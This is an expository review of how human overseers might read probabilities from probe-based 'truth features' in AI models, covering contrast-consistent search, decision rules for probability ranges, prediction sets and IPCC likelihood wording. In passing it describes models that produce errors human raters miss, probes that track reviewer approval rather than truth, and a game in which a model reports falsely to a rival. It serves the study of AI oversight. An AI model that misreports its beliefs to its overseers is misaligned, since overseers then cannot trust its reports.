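# How human overseers interpret probability ranges and point estimates from AI systems

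## How candidate truth features give an overseer several probabilities

An AI system that judges whether a statement is true can attach a probability to its judgement. A human overseer must accept, reject or investigate the system's output without being able to check it fully, and so has to act on that probability. The system may report one number, a range, or only its most cautious number. Researchers have long studied how people interpret such reports in climate assessments, intelligence estimates and weather forecasts. The question now arises for AI too, because researchers can find several signals inside a single model that each seem to represent whether a statement is true, and these signals sometimes disagree.

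Suppose an AI system has rewritten thousands of lines of a bank's payment software. The new code passes the tests, but the programmer on duty cannot tell by reading it whether it is safe to deploy. Asking the system does not settle the question either. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate human text can repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained on human ratings can produce errors the raters miss. Making the model larger is unlikely to help by itself, because the problem is what the training rewards.

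Burns and colleagues proposed reading the model's activations instead of relying on its answer. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to these activations. If a probe separates true statements from false ones, it has picked up a candidate truth feature. The feature may represent truth, or it may track something that usually goes along with truth, such as what a human would say.

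### Training a probe without labels

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, a method that doesn't need anyone to supply correct answers. The experimenter takes a set of yes–no questions, such as whether a given code change is safe, writes each one out with the answer "Yes" and again with "No", and records the model's activations for both versions. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the last word, the experimenter subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then takes a weighted sum of what is left for each text and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, called p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

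Training adjusts the weights so as to make two penalties small across all the questions:

- consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- confidence: (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency penalty reflects the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. A probe could satisfy that rule by answering 0.5 to everything, which the confidence penalty is meant to prevent. If the probe gives "the change is safe" a probability of p⁺ = 0.96 and "the change is not safe" a probability of p⁻ = 0.06, the consistency penalty is 0.0004 and the confidence penalty is 0.0036. The final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, or 0.95.

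Burns and colleagues tried this on six models and ten datasets. On the five models that had not already trained on most of the test datasets, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for bias towards one answer. Other probes, which were trained on the correct answers, reached 83.7%. In another test, the experimenters put several wrongly answered questions before each new one. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed about the same (82.1% before, 83.8% after). The model's output seems to have gone wrong while its internal record stayed right, but correctly answered examples had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may explain the drop.

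Even when a run succeeds, the training objective doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". For the code change, choosing the wrong side turns 0.95 into 0.05. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose the labelling with the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the answers, but they also sketched a way to choose without labels.

### A short list, or arbitrary features

Negating a statement flips its truth value and also what a human would say about it. Collin Burns, the method's first author, recognised this problem and offered a chain of tentative hypotheses about how to get round it in future models that surpass people.

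Burns supposed that such a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features. Whether a statement is true and whether a human would think it true both help predict text, but whether a particular celebrity would think it true is rarely worth computing unless the prompt asks. Researchers could list the features by finding one, searching for another that passes the same consistency test but does not correlate with the first, and repeating the search. If actual truth is on the list, they would then have to identify it. Burns usually imagined that this would take one to three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. The choice might not need human labels, because on questions too hard for any person, a feature for human opinion should hover around 0.5 while a feature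 for the model's own verdict should stay near 0 or 1.

An overseer gets several probabilities when the listing succeeds and the picking does not.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can pass the consistency test perfectly by tracking any yes–no property of the questions. For example, the property could be that a code change touches an even number of files. A probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. Then p⁺ always equals 1 − p⁻ and the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻ is always 0, so both penalties are zero. The proof shows that such probes are possible, but which probe the training finds depends on what stands out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to investigate this.

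They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of the probes separated the two words perfectly. Real data does not look like that, so they next inserted the opinion of a character called Alice about each review. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion and missed the sentiment of the review. In a subtler version, Alice merely had a habit of answering wrongly about companies, and almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting points, followed Alice on that topic. (A duller explanation also fits the case of the stated opinion, as Farquhar and colleagues admit: the probe may only register whether two words in the prompt match.)

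They also doubted that there are only a few candidates. Features for superstitions and for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would all help a model predict internet text. Their argument is decisive against the consistency test, because a feature can pass it without having anything to do with truth. Their argument about the number of candidates is weaker, because a feature that could exist may not be prominent in any actual model.

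### Findings on truth directions since 2025

Much of the later work concerns truth directions, which are directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones. There is good evidence that they exist and don't just reflect wording. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows one forming during training in a one-layer toy model, even when every training sequence is true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a classifier that uses only the words. After training on statements that compare numbers, the word classifier was right about Spanish–English translations 49% of the time, compared with 97% for the probes. In the same comparison, however, probes trained only on "larger than" statements were right about "smaller than" statements 7% of the time in a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% in one with 70 billion.

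Truth probes seem to generalize better in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, but on all six in the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probe scores also don't simply follow what a model says. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and assert those figures' false beliefs. Fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the probe scores for these beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. By contrast, training that makes a model broadly misaligned raised the scores of falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28.

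The clearest example of how two good candidates come to disagree is a small game in Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). A model is told a secret bit and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game requires are the same, so a probe fitted on those trials could be measuring either. Jayabahu compared two such probes, both perfect on fresh ally trials. On rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, where the score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true case above a random false one (0.5 is guessing). An overseer who validated both probes on the cases that people can check would have found no difference between them. Adding labelled rival trials to the fitting data gave probes that ranked every rival trial correctly, but an overseer lacks such labels. The game is very simple and the prompt states the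 bit outright, so we can infer little about ordinary questions from the size of the gap.

Other work finds similar divergence in less artificial material. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi fitted probes to simple facts at every layer of a model. The probes in layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, but the problem had disappeared by the middle layers, so the choice of layer alone can produce rival candidates. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes for five types of truth mostly carry over to one another, but score about 0.55 when a model changes its answer to please the user. Training on all the domains together fixed this and yielded five directions at right angles to one another that each worked well across domains. A model can store the same information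 several times, so these directions may reflect a single notion of truth, in which case the probes would return much the same answers. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that in small models, the larger the share of facts the model cannot produce, the less a single truth axis captures of what a full probe can read.

None of these experiments counted the truth-like features in a model, so the figure of one to three bits is still a guess. They do show that probes can agree wherever people can check them and disagree elsewhere.

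### Four reports from three candidates

Suppose three candidate truth features pass every check and give probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 that the code change is safe. Nobody knows which of them, if any, tracks whether the change is safe. One might instead track whether a human reviewer would approve it. The system can report the three numbers to the overseer in four ways.

| Report | What the programmer sees |
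|---|---|
| Average | 0.75 |
| Worst case | 0.40 |
| Range | 0.40 to 0.95 |
| Full list | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 |

The average is a point estimate, a single number offered as the best guess. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some support for using one number. For the best models, at least, a single stated probability accounted for over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from many of the model's responses. This is evidence that the answers are coherent, but answers can also be coherent if they track what reviewers like to hear. Averaging also assumes that errors cancel out. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach by combining up to 256 probes, weighted by how far they agreed with one another or by their success on an easier task. The combinations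 helped with some distracting features but not reliably with others. If two of the three candidates track a reviewer's approval, the average gives them together twice the weight of the one that tracks the truth.

A worst-case report gives only the least favourable probability, because an unnecessary investigation does less harm than a failed payment system. Its weakness is that adding a candidate can lower the probability but never raise it. The theorem of Farquhar and colleagues implies that if passing the consistency test were enough to join the list, there would always be an arbitrary feature that gave the code change a probability of 0 and another that gave it 1. The worst case would then be 0, and the range 0 to 1, for every statement. The usefulness of both reports therefore depends on how well the candidates are screened beforehand.

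The range gives the lowest and highest values but omits the middle one. Its midpoint is 0.675, lower than the average of 0.75, because the range does not show that two candidates are close together near the top. The full list shows this, and it also shows a different kind of uncertainty. A range from one source expresses imprecision, which many papers call ambiguity, while several sources with different values express conflict. A system that reports only "0.40 to 0.95" therefore presents the conflict among the three candidates to the programmer as imprecision.

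### What the numbers mean

The code change is either safe or unsafe, so the programmer's uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge rather than chance. Each candidate's probability reflects uncertainty about the code, and the spread between the probabilities reflects further uncertainty about which candidate to trust.

A source is calibrated if its probabilities match how often statements are true, so nine in ten of the statements it puts at 0.90 are true. Contrast-consistent search doesn't ensure calibration, because its confidence penalty pushes answers away from the middle. A perfectly consistent probe that gives 0.40 incurs a penalty of 0.16, forty times that of the probe in the earlier example that gave 0.95. Burns and colleagues left calibration to later work. Bao and colleagues found that truth probes were calibrated on some question-answering tasks, but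 Canavan and colleagues found that label-free methods were about as confident on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics.

Checking a range is harder still. If a forecast gives an 80% chance that tomorrow's temperature will be between 14 and 19 degrees, the thermometer reading will fall inside or outside that interval. A probability range covers the chance of a single event, so the outcome never falls inside it, because the change turns out either safe (1) or unsafe (0). Over many statements with the range 0.40 to 0.95, success rates of 45% and 90% would both fit. The range also has no stated chance of containing the right value, since its ends are the lowest and highest probabilities from the candidate features.

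Readers may take the middle of the range as the best estimate (midpoint reading) or give one end more weight than the other (endpoint weighting). Any of the four reports could also cause anchoring, in which a number someone has seen pulls their later estimate toward it. In a worst-case report, the only number that could act as an anchor is 0.40. Each of these habits affects reliance, which is how far the programmer's decision follows the report, and over-reliance, which is following the report when it is wrong.

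No experiment appears to have shown overseers reports from candidate truth features. The studies of probes tested the probes themselves, without readers. The evidence on readers comes from comparable settings, in which people read climate reports, forecasts, the views of disagreeing experts, advice with intervals and the predictions of AI systems. The main weakness of the comparison is that a weather forecaster builds up a record on the same kind of question that people ask, whereas a candidate truth feature has a record only on questions that someone could already answer.

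## What a decision-maker can infer from a range

Whether the programmer should approve the code change depends on the stakes as well as on the probability that the change is safe. Suppose that approving a safe change gains the bank 3 units, approving an unsafe one loses 7, and rejecting the change gives 0. If p is the probability that the change is safe, approval has an expected payoff of 3p − 7(1 − p), or 10p − 7. This is positive when p is above 0.70, so a programmer who wants the highest expected payoff approves the change above 0.70 and rejects it below.

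The three candidates gave 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The verdict depends on which single number the programmer takes from them.

| Number used | Probability | Expected payoff of approving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 0.75 | +0.5 | Approve |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.675 | −0.25 | Reject |
| Worst case | 0.40 | −3 | Reject |

A programmer who sees "0.40 to 0.95" and takes the midpoint will reject a change that they would accept if they used the average. Whether that is a mistake depends on what a sensible person could infer from the range.

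### Rules for deciding with a range

If the whole range lies on one side of 0.70, every probability in it favours the same action, so the programmer needs no special rule. The range 0.40 to 0.95 straddles the threshold, so approving is better at some probabilities and rejecting at others. The economist Charles Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that in such cases nobody can claim a choice is optimal, only that it is reasonable by some stated criterion. He discusses two criteria that don't require weights on the possibilities.

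A decision-maker using maximin picks the action with the best worst case. Approving has an expected payoff of −3 if the true probability is 0.40, the low end of the range, and rejecting has a payoff of 0 whatever the probability, so they reject. The upper end of the range doesn't affect this choice, so they would also reject if the range were 0.40 to 0.99.

The minimax regret rule selects the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best action is smallest. If 0.40 is right, rejecting is best, and approving loses 3. If 0.95 is right, approving is best, and rejecting forgoes a gain of 2.5. The largest regret is 3 for approving and 2.5 for rejecting, so the programmer should also reject under this rule. When there are only two actions, the rule always agrees with the midpoint, because both compare how far the two ends of the range lie from the threshold. Here the lower end is 0.30 below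 the threshold and the upper end is only 0.25 above it. Deciding by the midpoint can therefore be justified even for someone who doesn't believe that it is the most likely value.

The Hurwicz rule, proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives the low end a weight α and the high end a weight 1 − α. Maximin is the special case where α is 1. For the code change, the weighted value is 0.40α + 0.95(1 − α). The programmer should approve if this is at least 0.70, which requires α to be at most about 0.45. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2024), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, interpret α as a person's attitude to ambiguity and treat weights above one half as typical. By that standard, a typical decision-maker would reject the change.

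It is hard to infer someone's beliefs from their decisions. Suppose a programmer finds a bet on the change being safe as attractive as a bet with a known 62% chance of winning. The programmer may believe that the probability is 0.62, or may accept the whole range and put a weight (α) of 0.6 on the low end. An experimenter who sees only the choice cannot distinguish these cases. Abdellaoui and colleagues solved this problem by offering bets on urns whose contents people knew only in part, such as an urn with at least 40% red balls and at least 5% blue ones. If someone is indifferent between betting on the urn and betting on the event, and also between betting against each, then their range for the event is the same as the urn's range, whatever their α.

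Manski's criteria can also lead to a compromise. Suppose the bank could choose what share of its payments to send through the new code, and gains and losses grew in proportion to that share. The minimax-regret choice would be to send about 45%. The largest regret would then be about 1.4, compared with 2.5 if the bank rejected the code outright. The maximin choice would still be to send none.

These rules count every candidate equally, although some may have passed the checks more convincingly than others. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) explores multiplying the payoffs in each possibility by that possibility's degree of membership. This works well for expected payoffs and for minimax regret. If the candidate that gave 0.40 had a membership of 0.5 and the others had 1, the largest regret from approving would fall from 3 to 1.5, and the programmer would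 approve. The method fails for maximin, because a possibility with zero membership turns every payoff into 0, and that 0 becomes the worst case where the other payoffs are positive. It is therefore hard to correct a worst-case report by discounting doubtful candidates.

An experimenter can firmly judge a human reader's verdict from the range alone in only a narrow set of cases. Approving when the whole range lies below 0.70 is an error under all these rules. If the range is 0.40 to 0.95, either verdict can be reasonable, so the experimenter needs further evidence before calling the reader mistaken, such as a change of verdict when only the wording changes.

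### Where the range came from

The midpoint is the natural best estimate if every value in the range is equally likely. In *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, Smithson (2015) points out that a reader may have good reason to assume that some values are more likely than others. He compares the midpoint with two models based on how a bookmaker or a tax office might take a cut from bets.

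In the linear-vacuous model, the source has a best estimate P and holds back a margin w. It reports (1 − w)P as the lower value and (1 − w)P + w as the upper one. This amounts to giving the estimate a weight of 1 − w and giving the rest to complete ignorance, a range from 0 to 1. A reader who knows this can work backwards:

P = lower / (1 − upper + lower)

For a range of 0.40 to 0.95, the result is 0.40/0.45, or 0.889. The model would suit an AI system that put 45% of its trust in a candidate giving 0.889 and had no basis for a conclusion if that candidate was wrong.

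Smithson's capital-gains model imitates a tax on winnings and leads to a different formula:

P = upper / (1 + upper − lower)

This gives 0.95/1.55, or 0.613. The programmer should approve based on the linear-vacuous estimate and reject based on the capital-gains one, even though the range is the same.

The capital-gains figure needs caution because the model can produce upper values above 1, as it does for a best estimate of 0.9 and a tax of one half. If the tax falls equally on bets for and against the change, the best estimate is about 0.78. That reverses this model's result, but Smithson's point still holds because 0.78 and the midpoint of 0.675 remain on opposite sides of the threshold.

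A reader who departs from the midpoint therefore isn't necessarily a pessimist or an optimist. The ranges 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.7 both have a midpoint of 0.45, but their linear-vacuous estimates are 0.429 and 0.40. When Smithson tested the three models on survey data, the midpoint came closest to most people's own best estimates, but this doesn't show that readers ought to use it.

The range from the candidate truth features is formed differently again, by taking the lowest and highest of three numbers. In an example from Manski, data from three clinicians put patients' probability of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If all three ranges are sound and the patients have the same chance of survival, the true value must lie in all of them, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. If only one range is sound and nobody knows which, the value could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. The candidate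 truth features are like this second case.

The true probability can lie outside the range spanned by the sources' reports. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) describes two weather forecasters over a period split into thirds.

| Part of the period | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Actual frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
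| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose two forecasters give the probability of rain each day over a period with three equal parts. The first gives 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 in the three parts, and the second gives 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. It rains on two-thirds of the days in the first and last parts and never in the middle part. Both forecasters are calibrated. For example, the days when the first gives 1/3 are split evenly between the first and middle parts, so it rains on a third of them. But it never rains on the days when both give 1/3. Someone who should prepare whenever the probability of rain exceeds 1/2 would never prepare if they used the average of the two forecasts, which is 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. If they looked at both forecasts instead, they would prepare whenever the two differ, because the probability of rain is then 2/3.

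Calibration rarely determines the answer as exactly as it does in this example. In general, Guo and colleagues consider all the probabilities that calibration allows for each combination of forecasts, and find the decision rule with the best guaranteed payoff. An overseer could not yet do this with candidate truth features, because nobody knows whether they are calibrated on the hard questions. The example still shows that reporting only a range can lose information, since "1/3 to 2/3" omits which source gave which value.

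### The case for a single number

Some people think it is a mistake to give a range for a probability. The programmer has to approve or reject, and either choice amounts to treating the probability as above or below 0.70. If the programmer can say how much to trust each candidate, the weighted average is the probability, and the range adds nothing to the decision. If the candidates at 0.95 and 0.90 get equal weight, approval is the better choice as long as the candidate at 0.40 gets less than about 43% of the total weight. On this view, someone who refuses to choose weights still acts as if the low candidate's weight were above or below 43%.

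Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a source gets its best expected score only by reporting what it believes. Squared error is strictly proper for single probabilities. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a theorem that no continuous scoring rule with a single-number score is strictly proper for probability ranges. Developers who want to train a system to report honest ranges therefore lack the simple tool they have for single probabilities.

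A point estimate of 0.75 doesn't show how much new evidence could change it. One programmer may have seen three of four similar changes succeed, and another 300 of 400. Both might say 0.75, but one more failure would lower the first programmer's success rate to 0.60 and barely change the second's. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, proposes giving the exact best guess together with how far it might move, such as "0.37, but an hour's thought might change it by a factor of two". For the code change, the system could report 0.75 and add that finding out which candidate to trust would change this to 0.95, 0.90 or 0.40. Weighted equally, those three values average 0.75. The average has to match the current estimate, because anyone who expected the evidence to raise the estimate should have raised it already.

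The main objection is that nobody may have good grounds for the weights. Even equal weights depend on which candidates researchers have found. If they found a fourth that nearly duplicated the one at 0.40, the average would fall to about 0.66 and the verdict would change. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for precise predictions that rest on assumptions this fragile. He argues that researchers should be honest about the limits of their knowledge if they want people to trust it.

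Manski also questions the common defence that averages tend to be more accurate than the individual predictions. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors, whatever the truth is. If the code change is safe, the squared error of the average, 0.75, is 0.063, while the three candidates' squared errors average 0.124. If it is unsafe, the figures are 0.563 and 0.624. The average has the smaller error in both cases, so this is no evidence that the candidates know anything about the code.

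Ranges seem to correspond to something in people's minds. In three experiments using their urn method, Abdellaoui and colleagues found that most of the beliefs they elicited were ranges with some width, and that these were wider when people had less information. Ranges are therefore unlikely to be only a careless way of speaking, but these findings don't establish whether people make better decisions with them.

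### When more checking is worth its cost

Defenders of ranges reply, more practically, that the programmer can investigate instead of approving or rejecting, and that a range helps to show when investigating is worthwhile.

The expected value of perfect information is the expected payoff of someone who will learn the truth before acting, minus the expected payoff of the best action now. A programmer who knew the truth would approve only safe changes, for an expected payoff of 3p, or 2.25 at p = 0.75. Approving now has an expected payoff of 0.5, so an audit that settled the question would be worth up to 1.75.

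Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, examines this quantity when the evidence supports a set of probabilities. One approach is to calculate it for every probability in the set. For the code change, it is 1.2 at 0.40, rises to 2.1 at the threshold of 0.70, and falls to 0.35 at 0.95. An audit is worth buying at every probability in the set if it costs less than 0.35, and at none of them if it costs more than 2.1. Between those costs, whether to buy it depends on which probability is right. Iskandar proves that the lowest value always occurs at one of the extreme members of the set, but the highest may lie between them. Here, checking only the three candidates would give a maximum of 1.2 instead of 2.1.

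The other approach is to fix a decision rule and ask what information is worth to someone who follows it. A programmer using maximin can guarantee 0 without an audit and an expected 1.2 with one, so they should pay up to 1.2 for it. Someone using maximin should sometimes pay more for information than any single probability would justify. In Iskandar's example, there are two possible states and no information about which one holds. Each of two actions gains 1 in a different state and loses 1 in the other. Either action could lose 1, while knowing the state guarantees a gain of 1, so the information is worth 2 under maximin but at most 1 under any single probability.

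A single number is enough to work out the value of a complete audit, as the calculation for 0.75 shows, but not the value of research into which candidate to trust. With equal weights, learning which to trust would lead to an expected payoff of 2.5, 2 or 0, for an average of 1.5, which is 1 more than approving now. If all three candidates had given 0.75, the research would be worth nothing. Lewis's proposal conveys this information as well as the full list does, so the two camps differ little in practice when there are sensible weights. Without such weights, the programmer can still use the range to identify audits that are worth doing whichever candidate is right.

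A range can also lead a decision-maker to postpone a decision that a single number would settle. In a worked example in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026), a system can act as if a statement is true, act as if it is false, or defer. A wrong action carries a loss of 100, and deferring carries a loss of 45. The system's raw probability of about 0.63 favours acting as if the statement is true, while a recalibrated probability favours acting as if it is false. A third report gives 0.400 to "true" and 0.233 to "false" and leaves the rest unresolved, so the probability of truth could be anything from 0.400 to 0.767. The worst-case expected losses are then 60 for acting on "true", 76.7 for acting on "false" and 45 for deferring, so a decision-maker who minimises the worst-case loss would defer. This result depends heavily on the loss from deferring. If that loss were above 60,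 the same decision-maker would act as if the statement were true.

### Prediction sets

AI researchers often express uncertainty with a prediction set, which lists possible answers instead of giving a range of probabilities. The usual method, conformal prediction, uses a model's probabilities and a set of cases with known answers. For each case, the researcher calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. If there are 99 cases and the prediction sets are meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the prediction set for a new case contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. A code change with a 0.75 probability of being safe would get the set {safe}, and one with a 0.60 probability would get {safe, unsafe}.

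If the new cases resemble the old ones, at least 90% of such sets will contain the right answer on average. This doesn't mean that any particular set has a 90% chance of being right, and the sets may fail more often for some types of code than for others.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the best use of a prediction set is underdefined. Someone who wants the highest expected payoff and has a calibrated probability, but no other relevant knowledge, should simply act on it. A set doesn't indicate which of its members is more likely. Suppose a doctor initially gives three diagnoses probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% prediction set then lists only the second and third. Hullman and colleagues describe several things the doctor might do:

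- Keep the initial odds between the two listed diagnoses, which gives them 0.63 and 0.32 and leaves 0.05 for the first.
- Divide the probability equally between the two, ignoring the initial odds.
- Choose the treatment with the least bad outcome if either listed diagnosis is right.
- Look up how often each diagnosis turned out to be correct when the method produced this same set.

The last option gives the best expected payoff if the doctor has only the set to go on, but it requires records that few users have. Keeping the initial odds treats the set as though the method sorted diagnoses into separate groups, which it doesn't do. Smithson found the same difficulty with ranges, since the right inference depends on how the source arrived at its report. Hullman and colleagues add that a calibrated probability loses its clear advantage when the human knows something that the model doesn't, as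 a programmer familiar with the bank's older systems might.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study cautious decision-makers, who want the largest payoff they can count on with high probability, say 95%. The paper proves that well-designed prediction sets contain all the information such people need, and that their best policy is to choose the action with the best worst-case payoff across the answers in the set. The programmer would therefore reject if the set were {safe, unsafe}, because approval could lose 7, and approve if it were {safe}.

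This policy disregards what happens in the remaining 5% of cases. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) shows that it can perform badly for someone who cares about expected losses. The paper's rule starts with the worst loss inside the set. If a worse loss is possible outside the set, the rule adds the difference, multiplied by the chance that the set misses the right answer. Suppose the set is {safe} and there is at most a 5% chance that it is wrong for this particular change. Approval then has a worst-case expected payoff of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 7, or 2.5, and both policies approve. If a failure meant a loss of 70 instead of 7, the payoff would fall to −0.65. The paper's rule would then reject the change, but the cautious policy would still approve it because "unsafe" is not in the set.

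A worst case can refer to the least favourable probability or to the least favourable outcome. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against both. The system gives each answer a range of probabilities, which is wider when the training data contains few similar cases. It then chooses a single set of probabilities to limit the average loss in the worst cases. Two settings control how cautious it is, from using ordinary expected loss to using only the worst outcome that is still possible. In tests on classification and reinforcement learning, it avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss in average performance.

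The single probabilities that such a procedure produces already include a safety margin. In one of their examples, the true probabilities of two outcomes are 0.8 and 0.2, but the best risk-averse prediction is about 0.61 and 0.39. Suppose the more likely outcome is that the code change is safe. A programmer who took 0.61 for an ordinary probability would reject the change because 0.61 is below the threshold of 0.70, even though approving it has an expected payoff of +1 at the true probability of 0.8.

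## Climate reports: words with fixed probability ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes a fixed probability range for each probability word in its reports. When it states that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent, it means a probability of 90 to 100%. This makes the reports convenient for studying what readers infer from a range, because researchers can ask readers what number they think the IPCC meant and compare it with the official range.

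### The IPCC scale

GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports, lists the IPCC's terms, including three optional ones that its authors may add where appropriate.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (optional) | over 50–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
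| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can also rate their confidence in a finding on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. Both scales come from the IPCC's 2010 guidance. Janzwood noted in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC had not updated this guidance despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently. The Sixth Assessment Report, the latest complete one, still follows it, as the IPCC's *Back chapter figures* show. The seventh is in preparation, and the IPCC has scheduled expert review of one volume's first draft for August to October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

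All the categories except "about as likely as not" run to one end of the scale, so they overlap. An event with a probability of 97% is very likely, likely and more likely than not. *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, from the Canadian government report at changingclimate.ca, states that "likely" covers everything from just over 66% to 100%. In ordinary conversation, though, someone who thought rain had a 97% chance would normally say "very likely", so a listener who hears "likely" may conclude that the probability is between 67 and 90%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that the IPCC intends the wider range and that few readers would guess this.

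For "likely", the two interpretations have similar midpoints, about 78% and 83%. The midpoints are further apart for "more likely than not". A reader who assumes that range stops where "likely" begins will read it as 50 to 66%, with a midpoint of 58%, while the official range has a midpoint of 75%. With a threshold of 0.70, the programmer in the earlier example would reject the code change at 58% and approve it at 75%. A worst-case report can cause the same problem, because a programmer whose system reports a probability of "at least 0.40" has to guess how far above 0.40 it might be.

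The way a report prints a range also affects how readers interpret it. The IPCC's 2007 scale gave only one bound, such as "> 66%". Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers gave numbers further from 50% when they saw both bounds, as in "66–100%". The 2010 guidance prints both bounds, so experiments that used the 2007 format may understate how well the present ranges work.

### How readers interpret the words

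Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community and showed them 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability that the authors intended, along with the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with it. There were four groups:

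- The control group saw only the words.
- The translation group could also open the IPCC's table of ranges at any time.
- The wide group saw the official range beside the word in every sentence.
- The narrow group saw a smaller range, 5 or 10 points wide, from inside the official one.

The next table gives the median best estimates, with the first two groups combined and the last two combined.

| Term | Official range in 2007 | No range in the sentence | Range in the sentence |
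|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a range in the sentence, the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing the range beside the word reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The separate table helped much less. Only 13.5% of the low-to-high ranges given by the translation group, which had the table, lay wholly inside the official ones, compared with 6.1% in the control group (leaving out "more likely than not").

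Even when readers could see the ranges, their median interpretations of "likely" and "very likely" were close to the official lower bounds of 66% and 90%, and well below the midpoints of 83% and 95%. This could be endpoint weighting, since a range like "over 66%" includes only one number. Readers could also have compromised between the official range and their own sense of the word. The medians pool the wide and narrow groups, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

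Readers responded to the width of a range. For "very likely", the volunteers' own ranges were typically 23 points wide in the wide group and 11 in the narrow group. This suggests that a range can convey how precise an estimate is.

Double negatives in some sentences may have exaggerated the confusion about the negative terms. Budescu and colleagues had rewritten some sentences to balance the list, and three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue". A reader who lost track of the negatives would give a high number where a low one was correct. However, the volunteers' answers didn't differ systematically between sentences with the same term, so double negatives are probably not the main explanation.

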